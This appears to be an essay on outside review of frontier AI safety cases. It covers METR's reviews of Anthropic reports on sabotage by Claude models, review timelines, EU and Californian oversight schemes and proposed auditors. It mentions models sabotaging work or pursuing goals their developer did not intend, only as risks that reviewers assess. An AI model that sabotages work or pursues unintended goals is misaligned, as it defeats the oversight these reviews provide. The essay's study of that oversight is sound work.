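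A review of a document also covers much less than an inspection of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later risk report, published on 14 August 2026, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over 11 months. METR's April review would not have been expected to find this, because it covered only the section on automated research, not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Someone who heard that METR had reviewed "the Anthropic risk report" might reasonably assume that the review covered those sections too.

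In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The change shows how quickly a reviewer's agreement can go out of date. METR may still have been right in the spring, since the new report covers the period to 15 July and Anthropic had developed other models by then.

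### Time for a review

METR's three reviews took between three and ten weeks, and all of them ended after Anthropic had released the model.

| Subject of METR's review | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 21 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 52 |

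These are calendar days and include time METR spent waiting for answers, so they don't show how many hours each review took. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took roughly four person-months, or about 80 person-days. A developer that gave outsiders ten working days before a release would need eight full-time reviewers to match that effort.

Hiring more people would not speed up every part of a review. In the 21-day review, METR took 14 days to produce a first draft. In that time it sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. Anthropic then took six days to revise its report, and METR updated its review a day later. One day is enough to check whether the company has dealt with known objections, but it leaves little time to look for new faults in the revised text.

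Even the longest of these reviews would be useful before a release if the developer started it early enough. It could submit its threat list, planned tests and definition of unacceptable risk while it was still training the model, and add the test results later. Reviewers could then find a missing threat or a badly worded survey before the developer collected its evidence. They would still need time at the end, because the finished model might do something nobody had planned for.

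A slow review can also stay useful if everyone agrees which later models it covers. Anthropic set conditions for extending its 2025 report to newer models, and decided that Claude Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR agreed about Opus 4.1 after seeing confidential details of how it differed from Opus 4. In March 2026 METR asked for another condition, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because another company's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. Its April review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview because that model was more capable than Opus 4.6.

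Conditions like these are most useful when an engineer can check them without repeating the review. For example, engineers could disagree about whether a new model is "not much more capable", but they can check whether it "scores no more than 5 points higher on these three tests". A precise condition can still be wrong if the tests miss the ability that matters, so reviewers should examine the conditions as carefully as the rest of the safety case.

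### Public bodies and proposed auditors

EU law gives public authorities more power over these reviews than METR has under its voluntary arrangements with Anthropic. Under the AI Act (2024), the European Commission selects a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose AI models. Members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of AI providers. The panel can formally alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, but it does not approve safety cases.

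The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so. It can demand access to the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. This division of labour resembles the one in British nuclear regulation, where a committee advises and a separate body can stop the work.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models deals more directly with reviewers' qualifications. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign agree that the teams testing their most capable models will combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. A doctorate, recognised publications or three years' work in a relevant field can count as evidence of such expertise. Allowing different kinds of evidence is sensible, because newly qualified researchers may never have seen a real attack, while someone with long experience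 of investigating intrusions may have no doctorate.

Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer does not need them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe. It can also proceed without them if it has searched properly and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The second exception is realistic when so few people have the necessary skills, but it means that outsiders may not examine the newest dangers, where a second opinion would be most valuable. The code's evaluators also mainly test models, so someone still has to judge the argument that connects their results to a decision.

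Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to reviewers outside government. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, taking into account their independence from the industry. A certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Developers would therefore have had a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator notice repeated complaints about one auditor, but most complaints would probably concern faults already discovered.

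*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. An auditor who examines practices can find faults the safety case doesn't mention, such as a filter the company has switched off for one group of users. The auditor would need much more access and a wider range of skills than someone reviewing a document. Someone who can tell whether a staff survey supports its conclusion may not know how to check whether the company's filters are running.

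A company could also hire auditors only to check that it follows its own safety policy. This is easier to do consistently, because different auditors can compare the same records with the same written commitments. If a policy requires an internal review before each release, they can check whether and when one took place. But a company can fully comply with a weak policy. In the cyber example, a compliance auditor would confirm that the developer had compiled a threat list, as its policy required, but would have no reason to ask why the list omitted deceptive e-mails.
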